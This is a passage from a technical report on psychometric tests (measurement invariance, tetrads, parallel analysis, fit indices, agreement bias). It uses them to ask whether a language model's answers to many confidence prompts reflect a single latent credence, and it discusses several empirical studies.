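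At each step the researcher adds the new constraint and checks whether the factor model fits noticeably worse. The template in the example fails at the metric step. If its loadings were equal but its intercept were 0.70 lower for medicine, it would fail at the scalar step, and every medical proposition's η would appear about 0.52 lower than it is. A claim that a language model is more confident about history than about medicine therefore needs scalar invariance.

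What counts as a worse fit is partly convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* accepts a step if two common fit indices, CFI and RMSEA, worsen by no more than .010 and .015 respectively, but notes that there is no consensus on the cutoffs. In simulations by D'Urso and colleagues, the performance of these indices depended heavily on the number of items, so cutoffs borrowed from long questionnaires may work badly for four or five prompts.

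Item response theory usually tests one template at a time. A template shows *differential item functioning* if propositions with the same η but different topics have different probabilities of a yes. *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* describes a test that compares three logistic regressions:

logit P(yes) = β₁ + β₂θ

logit P(yes) = β₁ + β₂θ + β₃G

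logit P(yes) = β₁ + β₂θ + β₃G + β₄θG

Here θ could be a proposition's score on the other templates, and G is 1 for medicine and 0 for history. If adding β₃ improves the fit significantly, the template is shifted on medical propositions. If adding β₄ also improves the fit significantly, the template's slope differs too. For example, with β₂ = 2 and β₄ = −1.5, the slope is 2 for history and 0.5 for medicine.

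All these tests need an anchor, meaning at least one template that works the same way in both topics. If every template added one unit of log-odds to medical claims, the data would be the same as if the model had higher credences in those claims.

This report has no direct tests of confidence templates across topics, but results from translated benchmarks suggest what to expect. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to the answers of just over 100 language models, treating benchmark questions as items and languages as groups. In the two-parameter model, question difficulties in one language correlated with those in another at about .47 on average, and discriminations at only about .10. After adjusting for differences in overall difficulty between languages, 48% of the tested mathematics questions and 32% of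 the general-knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. If confidence templates vary across topics in a similar way, a template's loading estimated on one topic may be a poor guide to its loading on another.

### High loadings and shared flaws

A high loading shows that a template agrees with the other templates in the analysis, but they may all share the same flaw. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the components that inflate stated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question. Of the ten most important components under the original wording, six to eight recurred with each rewording. Averaging over such rewordings would therefore leave much of the inflation in place.

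Templates can also agree because they all track the difficulty of the question. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on the question's difficulty ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time. Difficulty is also partly shared across models. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) found in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* that Llama 2's token probabilities for its own answers predicted GPT-4's mistakes slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence did. A column of Llama 2's confidences might therefore have a fairly high loading in a table of GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 reported none of them.

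The template that best measures credence can have the lowest loading. Suppose three percentage prompts track how familiar a statement sounds, while a betting prompt correlates at .9 with the model's credence. If familiarity and credence correlate at .5, and the betting prompt is related to familiarity only through credence, the common factor will be close to familiarity and the betting prompt will load on it at about .45. A researcher who dropped the template with the lowest loading would discard the only good measure of credence in the set.

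## How to test whether one factor is enough

Factor-analysis software will estimate loadings for any set of templates, whether or not a single factor underlies the answers. The one-factor model can still fail to fit the data, because it allows only certain patterns of correlation between templates.

### Vanishing tetrads

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced factor analysis, found the oldest of these restrictions. There are three ways to split four templates into two pairs. Take the percentage, frequency, falsity and betting templates, with standardized loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs in each split gives

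percentage–frequency × falsity–betting = .72 × .24 = .1728

percentage–falsity × frequency–betting = .54 × .32 = .1728

percentage–betting × frequency–falsity = .36 × .48 = .1728

Each product contains every loading once, so all three equal .9 × .8 × .6 × .4. The difference between two of these products is a *tetrad*, and with one factor every tetrad is zero.

If shared misreadings raise the percentage–frequency correlation to .82, the first product rises to .1968 and the other two stay equal, so only one tetrad vanishes. Two latent variables with two indicators each produce this pattern, according to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012). The pair at fault can't be identified from this pattern, because a falsity–betting correlation of .273 instead of .24 would also raise the first product to .1968.

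A tetrad test can't detect a second factor that affects only one of the four templates. Suppose the betting template loads .8 on its own factor, such as willingness to gamble, and this factor correlates at .5 with the factor shared by the other three templates. The betting template's correlations with those three are then the same as if it loaded .8 × .5 = .4 on their factor. All six correlations match the example above, so every tetrad vanishes.

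Sample tetrads are never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a significance test. The usual chi-square test works in large samples if at least one of the four correlations in the tetrad is nonzero. When all four are zero, the test statistic has a different distribution, which *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) derives. Weakly correlated templates also pass too easily, because if every correlation lies between 0 and .10, no tetrad can be larger than .01, however many factors there are.

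Yes-or-no answers can keep the tetrads from vanishing even when one factor is enough. *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) shows that the tetrads still vanish if one template asks for a yes or no and the answers to the other three vary linearly with z. With two yes-or-no templates, they may not. For example, the answers to the noiseless prompts with thresholds of .20 and .80 correlate at .25 with each other and at .69 with z. Together with two noiseless linear templates, they give products of .25, .48 and .48, although z alone determines all four answers. The usual remedy is the *polychoric correlation*, which estimates how strongly the answers would correlate if the model gave them on a continuous scale. It assumes that the continuous answers follow a normal distribution.

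### Residual correlations and parallel analysis

A *residual correlation* is the observed correlation between two templates minus the correlation implied by the fitted model. van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, cite a recommendation that residuals average no more than .05. That standard is easy to meet with only four templates. If the percentage–frequency correlation is .82, a least-squares fit gives loadings of .96, .85, .57 and .38, and no residual is larger than about .02. The largest is between the falsity and betting templates, even though their correlation is the same as before. The fit has absorbed the misreadings shared by the percentage and frequency templates into higher loadings for those two. With eight or ten templates, the other correlations would constrain those loadings, and the residual would appear between the percentage and frequency templates.

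*Parallel analysis*, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates the number of factors by comparing the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix with those from random data. The first eigenvalue measures how much variance the strongest common pattern in the answers accounts for, the second does the same for the next strongest, and so on. They add up to the number of templates, and in the four-template example they are 2.38, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.27. The analyst simulates many tables of the same size with unrelated columns and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the simulated average or, in a stricter version, the 95th percentile. For 300 propositions and four templates, the simulated eigenvalues are roughly 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, so the analyst keeps only the first factor.

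Parallel analysis has a good record in simulations. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites a comparison of five methods in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate and about 65% of its errors were overestimates. It can also report too few factors. *Searching for G* warns that one common version tends to find a single factor when there are several highly correlated factors, and *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* found that parallel analysis performs very badly when loadings are weak. Borderline cases require judgment. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), parallel analysis supported five factors behind benchmark scores. In the scores that controlled for model size, a sixth factor was marginally above its simulated counterpart, and the study kept five.

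### Fit indices

*Confirmatory factor analysis* fits a model that the researcher has specified in advance and measures how far it is from the data. The basic measure is χ², which grows with the number of propositions N and with the gap between observed and implied correlations. If the model is true, χ² should be about equal to the degrees of freedom (df), the number of spare correlations, which is 2 for four templates. Since almost no model is exactly true, researchers usually report indices of approximate fit, which Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023), in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, review. The best known is

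RMSEA = √( max(χ² − df, 0) / ((N − 1) df) )

The SRMR is roughly the typical size of a residual correlation. The CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the templates are uncorrelated, with 1 as the best value. Common rules of thumb accept an RMSEA or SRMR of up to .08 and a CFI of at least .95.

Suppose two percentage templates measure one factor, two betting templates measure another, and the factors correlate at .8. The table shows the results of fitting a single factor to a very large sample, first with strong templates and then with weak ones.

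| | All loadings .8 | All loadings .4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a pair | .64 | .16 |
| Correlation between pairs | .51 | .13 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| RMSEA | .22 | .03 |
| CFI | .93 | .98 |
| SRMR | .05 | .01 |

The one-factor model is equally wrong in both columns, but it passes every rule when the templates are weak. Goretzko and colleagues warn in their review that poorly measured indicators can hide a model's misspecification in this way. With strong templates, the model clearly fails on RMSEA, narrowly fails on CFI, and passes on SRMR. Parallel analysis would keep one factor in both cases because the second eigenvalue is below 1.

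The RMSEA is also erratic when there are few degrees of freedom. Even if one factor accounts for four templates, a study with 100 propositions will get an RMSEA above .08 about 20% of the time. *Beyond Overlap*, which tested a short questionnaire about people's identification with AI, had an RMSEA of .10 with two degrees of freedom. It accepted the one-factor model based on a CFI of .98 and an SRMR of .03.

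Researchers can use simulation instead of the fixed cutoffs. In one approach that Goretzko and colleagues describe, the researcher generates many datasets from the fitted model and many from a version with an extra path, then looks for a cutoff that nearly all of the first set pass and nearly all of the second fail. With few propositions and unreliable templates, there may be no such cutoff, in which case the researcher can't tell from the data whether one factor is enough.

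### Predicting held-out templates

Another way to choose the number of factors is to compare how well each model predicts data it wasn't fitted to. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) found that this slightly outperformed parallel analysis and the RMSEA in simulations. With prompts, a researcher can estimate the templates' loadings from one set of propositions, then use a new set to test whether the factor score from all but one template predicts the answers to the remaining template. Smolin and Wilder test their latent variable this way and compare it with a two-dimensional one.

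A one-factor model can predict answers poorly even when it is correct. In the four-template example, where one factor is exactly right, the other three templates can predict at most 58% of the variance in the percentage answers and, because the betting template is noisy, at most 14% of the variance in the betting answers. A more informative test is whether a two-factor model predicts the same answers more accurately.

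Good prediction can also mislead if a near-duplicate of the hidden template remains in the data, because it will predict the template's errors along with its signal. It's safer to hide a whole answer format at once. The response functions must also be simple. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could in principle encode arbitrary behavior if the functions were flexible enough. For example, the first decimal place of z might determine the answer to one prompt and the second the answer to another. They rule this out by requiring answers to rise smoothly with z.

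### Three formats that barely correlate

The one-factor model appears to fail most clearly in a study by Ghosh and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between percentages, verbal labels and answer-or-pass decisions. They asked each of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 500 questions from each of six tiers: well-known facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult factual questions, school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two. Before running the study, they set a target correlation of at least .60 between the rankings of questions under any two formats.

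The correlation was .126 between percentages and labels, −.069 between percentages and the decision to answer, and .247 between labels and that decision. All three fell far short of the target, and together they are inconsistent with a single factor. With one factor, each correlation is a product of two loadings, so

r₁₂ r₁₃ r₂₃ = λ₁² λ₂² λ₃²

which can't be negative. Here the product is .126 × −.069 × .247 = −.002. The triad formula gives the percentage format a squared loading of (.126 × −.069)/.247 = −.035, which is impossible. van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, make the same point about any set of two positive correlations and one negative. They also prove that, with one factor, the correlation between two indicators must move closer to zero after controlling for the others. In this case,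 controlling for the decision to answer raises the correlation between percentages and labels from .126 to .148.

The negative correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −.111 to −.030. But the percentages were a poor measure, because 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. The decision to answer has only two values, and an agent that maximizes expected points should switch between them at a probability of two thirds, far below most of the percentages. Suppose the models passed on 27% of all questions, about the rate Ghosh and colleagues found among percentages of 90 or more. If we only distinguish percentages below 90 from the rest, there are too few low percentages to match the passes, so the highest possible correlation with the decision is .62, barely above the target of .60.

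If neither of two answers tends to fall as the latent variable rises, and their errors are independent, their correlation must be zero or positive. A ceiling and a two-valued answer can shrink that correlation to almost zero, but they can't make it negative. But pooling can reverse the sign, and these correlations pool five models and six tiers. Suppose percentages correlate at .20 with willingness to answer within each of two models. If the first model's percentages average 1.2 standard deviations higher than the second's, and its willingness to answer averages 1.2 standard deviations lower, the pooled correlation is −.12.

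Differences between models can easily be this large. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the average confidence of six frontier models ranged from 62.4 to 88.3, while DeepSeek V4's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.2 across its answers. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered far better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

The three correlations therefore show that one shouldn't treat these formats as interchangeable across small Qwen models, but not that any one model lacks a common factor on any one tier. To show that, one would need correlations within each of the 30 combinations, and preferably a fourth template.

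*Look It Up* (2025) reports a very different result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Each model was asked for its confidence between 0 and 1 in two wordings, on 100 queries with and without web search, and its two sets of ratings correlated at .84 to .88. These models are stronger, but the comparison is also much easier because both wordings use the same format.

### Correlations that pooling creates

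Ghosh and colleagues also provide an example of the opposite error. They compared verbal confidence with an internal signal from classifiers trained on the models' activations. The raw signals correlated at .086 when pooled over models and tiers. They then calibrated each signal separately to the model's accuracy within each combination of model and tier, and the pooled correlation rose to .83.

The two signals had not started to agree about individual questions. After calibration, both are high where a model is mostly right and low where it is mostly wrong, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the .83 to these differences in difficulty. If differences between combinations make up a share b of each signal's variance and the averages match perfectly, then

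pooled correlation = b + (1 − b) × correlation within combinations

With b = .82, a correlation of only .05 within combinations is enough to produce .83.

A wide mix of propositions can create a false single factor in the same way, even with one model and one topic. Almost any two templates will give high scores to obvious truths, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. Suppose one template tracks how familiar a statement sounds and another tracks the model's credence, and their scores correlate at .20 among doubtful propositions. If the researcher adds obvious truths and obvious falsehoods until they account for 80% of the variance in each template's scores, the correlation rises to .80 + .20 × .20 = .84.

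A good check is to repeat the analysis on the doubtful propositions alone. The researcher should choose them using separate data, such as a survey of people or a held-out template, because selecting on the answers under study would distort their correlations. The narrower range of credences also lowers reliability, so this check needs more templates or more samples per template.

### Extra factors that aren't there

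Extra factors can also be artifacts. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of five-point ratings, each generated from a single latent variable. Tests of model fit rejected the one-factor model in the vast majority of sets. Parallel analysis did better but still had a high risk of finding too many factors, especially with ordinary correlations or more than eight items. Using polychoric correlations reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

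Much of the risk of finding false extra factors comes from skew. Prompts whose ratings pile up at opposite ends of their scales can split into separate *difficulty factors* even when they measure the same thing, as can yes-or-no prompts with different thresholds. This can easily happen with a language model, which may give nearly every proposition a percentage above 90 and decline nearly every bet at long odds. Van der Eijk and Rose cite a case in which a true correlation of .75 appeared as .25 after continuous answers were converted to five-point ratings. In the simulations, more random noise slightly reduced the risk of false extra factors, so noisy prompts can look more one-dimensional than less noisy ones.

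Duplicate wordings also create extra factors. Suppose six templates each have a loading of .5, which implies a correlation of .25 between any two, but three are near-copies that correlate at .95 with each other. The second eigenvalue is then 1.17, above the value of about 1.1 expected by chance with 300 propositions. Parallel analysis would therefore retain a second factor, even though it consists only of errors the copies share.

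### Designing a fair test

A study that avoids these problems needs several templates in each answer format, worded differently enough that they aren't copies. It can then detect a method factor by comparing correlations within formats with correlations between formats. It also needs repeated samples from each template. Averaging them reduces the noise that hides misfit, and the differences between them show how much noise remains. The propositions serve as the sample for the factor analysis, and *Searching for G* reports that parallel analysis has difficulty with samples below 500. Testing 500 propositions in four formats, with three wordings per format and five samples per wording, would take 30,000 calls for one model on one topic.

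The researcher should analyze each model and topic separately before combining them. If there are too few propositions for that, the researcher can subtract the average for each pairing of model and topic from its answers before pooling them. This removes the differences in level that distort pooled correlations, but not differences in loadings. The researcher should use polychoric correlations or an item response model for ratings and yes-or-no answers, and should leave out any template that gets the same number for nearly every proposition, or rewrite it so that its answers vary.

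Smolin and Wilder come close to this design. They fit each model and subject area separately, with up to 500 cases and sixteen prompts. But their main data contain only one answer per prompt for each case, so a departure from the fitted curve could come from either the prompt's wording or random sampling.

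## An experiment that fits one latent belief to sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder ran the most direct test of whether one number per proposition is enough. They gave nine models sixteen prompts about each of 1,500 cases. The models range from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. The others are two larger Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

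The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical domain, the model reads the profile of a patient in a US health survey (age, weight, blood pressure history and so on) and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the werewolf team. The model reads the transcript available to one player and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third domain, it reads the materials of a social-science survey experiment and judges whether the average outcome was higher under Condition A than under Condition B.

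Three of the sixteen prompts ask for the probability directly, as a number from 0 to 1, as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a yes-or-no decision. One of these lets the model set its own standard for answering yes, for example by asking whether to screen the patient. Every prompt asks for reasoning before the answer.

### Twelve decisions that one credence should settle

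Each of the remaining twelve decisions comes with a standard for how confident the model should be before it says yes. There are four standards, each framed in three ways. In the threshold framing, the model should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least a stated value. In the cost framing, missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the betting framing, a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

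An agent with credence p expects to gain rp − (1 − p) points from the bet, which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). For the costs, screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has one of rp, so the agent should screen above the same value. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19 and chose the stated thresholds to match:

| r | Implied threshold | Choice at a credence of .15 | Choice at a credence of .25 |
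|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | no | no |
| 4 | 20% | no | yes |
| 9 | 10% | yes | yes |
| 19 | 5% | yes | yes |

The three prompts in each row should get the same answer. A credence of .15 therefore implies six yes answers and six no answers, if the agent cares only about expected points or costs. If a model screens at a threshold of 20% but declines the matching bet, its answers depend on the framing as well as on the patient.

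### Predicting the answers that the observer hasn't seen

The experiment fits each of the 27 combinations of model and domain separately. Each fit has a logistic curve for every yes-or-no prompt and uses the stated probability to anchor the latent belief z. When all 500 cases are usable, 320 are used to estimate the parameters, 80 to decide when to stop fitting, and 100 for testing.

The parameters stay fixed on the test cases. The observer sees some of a case's answers, works out how probable each value of z is, and predicts the remaining answers. Suppose that, given the three probability reports about a patient, z has a 25% chance of being .10, a 50% chance of being .20 and a 25% chance of being .30. If a betting prompt has a threshold of .20 and a slope of 2, the chances of a yes at those values are .165, .50 and .746. The predicted chance of a yes is their weighted average, .48.

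The main analysis predicts all thirteen decisions from the three reports and all three reports from the thirteen decisions, so it never uses a closely related prompt to predict the response to a hidden one.

The first measure of success is *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where .5 is chance. The second is R², the share of the variance in the answers that the predictions explain. For the capable models, concordance was about .8 to .95 and R² about 60 to 90%. If a decision goes each way half the time, calibrated predictions that give half the cases a 93% chance of a yes and the other half a 7% chance have an R² of about 75%. Less capable models scored much lower, and the ranking broadly followed their scores on a general index of capability.

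In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers achieved together. For example, if the stated probability had a concordance of .87 and the other answers together had .90, the figure would be 92% (.37/.40, since chance is .50).

One reason could be that a capable model estimates a probability in its reasoning under every prompt and then compares it with the stated standard. A threshold of 20%, for example, is of little use without an estimate. The common factor would then be a number that the model works out afresh for each of the sixteen prompts, with similar results. That would still be evidence of consistency, but we could infer less from it about answers that the model gives without reasoning.

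### New framings and the thresholds of weaker models

So far the observer has learned each prompt's curve from earlier examples. A further analysis takes this help away by using one formula for all the framings:

logit P(yes) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and α and β are the same for every prompt. If α is zero, the model has a 50% chance of saying yes when z equals τ, as instructed. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains. Finally, they changed both framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly .6 to .8. Predictions for the weaker models lost far more accuracy.

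In the separately fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes at a value of z close to the instructed threshold in each framing. Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B less closely still. Both models' thresholds also varied with the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing.

Suppose such a model, when given a threshold of 20%, says yes if z is above .20, but accepts the matching bet only if z is above .35. For a patient with z = .28, it will recommend screening and decline the bet. These decisions conflict, but one value of z predicts both. Similarly, the model that gives an event 60% and refuses a bet at 2:1 could still have a single latent belief. Smolin and Wilder add that a higher threshold for bets might be due to risk aversion, which need not be irrational.

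The differences between framings are also better established than the distances from the instructed thresholds. If the stated probabilities that anchor z are all too high, the fitted thresholds for all three framings will be too high as well, but the gap between the betting threshold and the others will remain.

### What the second dimension could have picked up

Neither flexible response curves nor a second latent number for each case improved the predictions much. In all 27 fits, Smolin and Wilder hid one answer at a time and predicted it from the other fifteen, and the three versions of the model performed almost identically.

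A reluctance to bet would appear as a second dimension only if it varied between cases, for example by being stronger for frail patients. A uniform reluctance would raise the betting thresholds equally for every case. If the reluctance varied, the four betting answers about one patient would agree more with each other than z can explain, and three of them would help to predict the fourth. A two-dimensional model could use this extra agreement to predict each answer when it is hidden, so the result is evidence against any large factor of this kind.

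It is weaker evidence against a moderate second factor, because yes-or-no answers carry so little information. Suppose the reluctance varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, enough to move a betting threshold from .20 to .29. Suppose also that the betting prompts have slopes of 2 and thresholds where the instructions put them. For a patient with z = .20, the three other bets would measure reluctance with an information of about 1.35, or an error variance of 0.74, even if the observer knew z exactly. Their reliability would be .25/(.25 + .74) = .25. A real second factor could therefore exist but improve the predictions very little.

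The choice of standards also makes the test less sensitive. All twelve specified thresholds are at one third or below, so an agent that follows the instructions will say yes to all twelve whether its credence is .45 or .80. Nearly all the information about the upper half of the scale therefore comes from the three reports and the one open decision. This matters least for kidney disease, which 18% of the test patients had, and more for Werewolf, where 48% of the target players were werewolves.

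The small sample also makes any benefit from a second dimension harder to detect. The one-dimensional model has 44 parameters and the two-dimensional model has 101, and each is fitted to at most 320 cases. Llama 3.1 70B gave a full set of usable answers for only 63% of the Werewolf cases, which leaves about 200 for training and 63 for the test. With 100 test cases, half of them yeses, a concordance of .90 has a standard error of about .03. Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise, and averaging over prompts helps, but a small improvement in one domain could easily go unnoticed.

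Much larger datasets can reveal a second dimension that is almost the same as the first. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed about 14 million right-or-wrong answers from 1,000 models to questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They gave each model one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else. The two abilities correlated at .965, so only about 7% of the variance in one was independent of the other, but using both still predicted held-out answers better than using a single ability. The rows of their data are models rather than propositions, so the result isn't evidence about credences. Still, we could hardly expect a test on 100 cases to detect a second dimension this close to the first.

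One number predicted these answers about as well as two did. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to forecast a model's decisions, but it doesn't establish that the answers have exactly one common cause.

The domains also limit how far the result extends. All the cases in a domain pose the same question, and each describes different evidence. If the credences from two prompts both depend on a patient's age and medical history, their rankings of the cases will largely match. Propositions such as the one about Lake Baikal come with no evidence, and a mixed list of them has no common set of clues. This experiment doesn't show whether one factor would fit such a list as well.

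### Answers that share their reasoning

Each prompt asks for new reasoning, so two answers about the same patient can differ because the model reasoned differently, even if the prompts are equivalent. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for the probability, which gave 25 stated probabilities per case.

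Differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variance among the probabilities for one case. For example, if the 25 probabilities have a standard deviation of .10, differences in reasoning account for a standard deviation of about .07, and answers that continue the same reasoning still have a standard deviation of about .07.

A second version of the experiment sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and continued each with all sixteen prompts. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, but even those usually predicted each other to some extent. So part of z seems to belong to the model and part to the particular conversation. The main experiment, where every answer had its own reasoning, treats the second part as noise.

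The shared text may also be enough by itself to produce agreement. If the reasoning ends by calling the disease quite unlikely, any competent reader would give a low probability and decline most of the bets. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested something close to this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the reasoning and estimated the uncertainty from it. With long reasoning, its estimates separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (.841 against .851, where .5 is chance). Podolak and Verma infer that DeepSeek forms its confidence while reasoning and has no hidden confidence to read out. The result is also consistent with DeepSeek already having a confidence and putting it into the text.

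### Why small Qwen models gave such different results

The weak correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found between confidence formats in small Qwen2.5 models look irreconcilable with a concordance of .9. The two measures are on different scales, though. Suppose 73% of the decisions in the answer-or-pass format were to answer. Without ties, a concordance C then corresponds to a rank correlation of

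√(3 × .73 × .27) × (2C − 1) = .77 × (2C − 1)

A concordance of .90 converts to a correlation of .62, and one of .80 to .46, so some of the successes in Smolin and Wilder's study would have missed Ghosh and colleagues' target of .60. The two correlations involving these decisions, .247 and −.069, correspond to concordances of about .66 and .46, and ties would bring both nearer to .5. Smolin and Wilder also predict from several answers at once, within one model and domain, while Ghosh and colleagues correlate single answers pooled over models and tiers. These differences explain some of the gap between the two studies, but not most of it.

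Capability is the explanation with the most direct support, because Smolin and Wilder found lower concordance in less capable models. Gemma 3 4B, their only model in the size range of the Qwen models, was among those whose decisions followed z weakly and noisily. But their nine models also differ in family, age and training, and nobody has run the sixteen prompts on Qwen2.5.

Reasoning before answering may matter as much. Ghosh and colleagues describe their formats as requests for a number, a label or a decision, and don't mention asking for reasoning first. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* compared prompts with and without reasoning in six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. Without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of decisions contradicted the probability the model had stated in the same response. The rate fell to 5 to 8% in three of the models when they reasoned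 first, though the smaller ones still often failed.

That improvement is in applying the payoffs to a probability that is already written down. For prompts to agree, the model must also give the same probability in separate conversations, and reasoning made no clear difference to that. The study compared the probability a model gave from the evidence alone with the one it gave when the prompt also described a decision. After allowing for sampling noise, the two differed by .16 to .24 without reasoning and by .10 to .27 with reasoning or a worked example.

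Reasoning also has mixed effects on a model's confidence in its own answers. When Podolak and Verma's model reasoned for 100 to 500 tokens, it stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 80% of the time, up from 56%. This ability improved even on factual questions where accuracy did not. But *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that longer reasoning inflates stated confidence, which would push more ratings toward the top of the scale and make them less informative.

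The two studies also measure credence in different things. Smolin and Wilder's study measures a model's credence in an event that the prompt names, which may be very unlikely. The Qwen study measures a model's credence that its own answer is correct. A model tends to give the answer it finds most probable, so its credences in its own answers will usually be higher than in rival answers and span a narrower range, which lowers every correlation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models' stated confidence in their own answers ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53 to 60% of the time across four models. Stated confidence still helped predict whether the model would abstain after the analysis controlled for a second, calibrated measure of confidence. Two noisy measures of a single quantity would each improve the prediction in the same way,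 so this result doesn't establish that there are two dimensions.

Ceiling effects are partly due to the choice of event. Seven in eight of the percentages the Qwen models gave were 90 or higher. Cacioli attributes such ceilings to the combination of model, prompt and task rather than to the models alone. One of the five models, the 7-billion-parameter base model, had a related problem with the labels, using essentially only "certain" and "no idea". But a ceiling on the percentages can't explain why labels and decisions correlated at only .247, since neither is a percentage.

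Neither study varies any of these four conditions while holding the others fixed, so their relative importance is untested. The choice of event would be easy to isolate. A researcher could give the Qwen models a mix of right and wrong answers from other sources and ask in all three formats how likely each is to be correct. If the percentages spread out and the correlations rose, the earlier result would be due more to the event and the ceiling than to the models. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability, a researcher could run the same formats with and without a request for reasoning on Qwen2.5 7B and on one of the GPT-5.6 models.

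## Second factors from agreement bias and answer format

In all thirteen of Smolin and Wilder's yes-or-no prompts, a yes counts in favor of the event. If a model were more inclined to say yes about some patients than about others, regardless of what it believed, all thirteen answers would shift together, and part of that inclination could be mistaken for belief. To separate the two, a researcher needs prompts on which a no counts in favor of the event.

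The simplest pair asks "Is it true that Lake Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes combined?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is it false that...?" Let θ be the latent value of the proposition in log-odds, and b the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. The log-odds of a yes are then

"Is it true?": θ + b

"Is it false?": −θ + b

In log-odds, θ is half the difference between the two answers, and b is half their sum. Suppose the model answers yes to the first question with probability .90 (2.20 in log-odds) and to the second with probability .25 (−1.10). Then θ = 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of .84, and b = 0.55.

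If b is 0.55 for every proposition, it is only an intercept, and the two forms correlate at exactly −1. Like a reluctance to bet, agreement bias becomes a second factor only if it varies across propositions, for example because the model is more likely to answer yes to claims that sound familiar.

The correlation between the forms shows how much it varies. If θ and b are unrelated and there is no other noise, each form has variance σ_θ² + σ_b², and the covariance between them is σ_b² − σ_θ². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives

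share of variance due to agreement bias = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −.2 therefore implies that agreement bias accounts for 40% of the variance. A researcher who asked only "Is it true?", in however many wordings, would find a single factor equal to θ + b, which would correlate with θ at √.6 = .77. Reversing half the prompts would solve this, because b cancels when the researcher flips the sign of the reversed answers and averages the two kinds.

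Noise and misreading can also look like agreement bias. Noise pulls the correlation toward zero, so if b never varied but each form had as much error variance as true variance, ρ would be −.5 and the formula would give a bias of 25%. Repeating each form reveals the noise, because two runs of the same form would correlate at only .5. Dividing −.5 by .5 then gives the correct correlation of −1. As for misreading, if θ averages zero and the model overlooks the word "false" for a random fifth of the propositions, ρ is −.6 and the formula gives a bias of 20%. The large values of b would then be positive for propositions the model accepts and negative for those it rejects.

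### Reversed questions in questionnaires and surveys

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied the same algebra to personality tests. They gave 56 models a 300-item inventory, one item per conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Some items point toward a trait ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) and others away from it ("I keep my cool"). On a rating scale with midpoint m, their equation for respondent i and item j is

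x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. For neuroticism, the models' averages on forward and reversed items correlated at +.68, so the bias share is (1 + .68)/2 = .84. In people the correlation was −.82 and the share .09. Over the five traits, agreement bias made up 81 to 90% of the variance between models and 9 to 16% of the variance between people.

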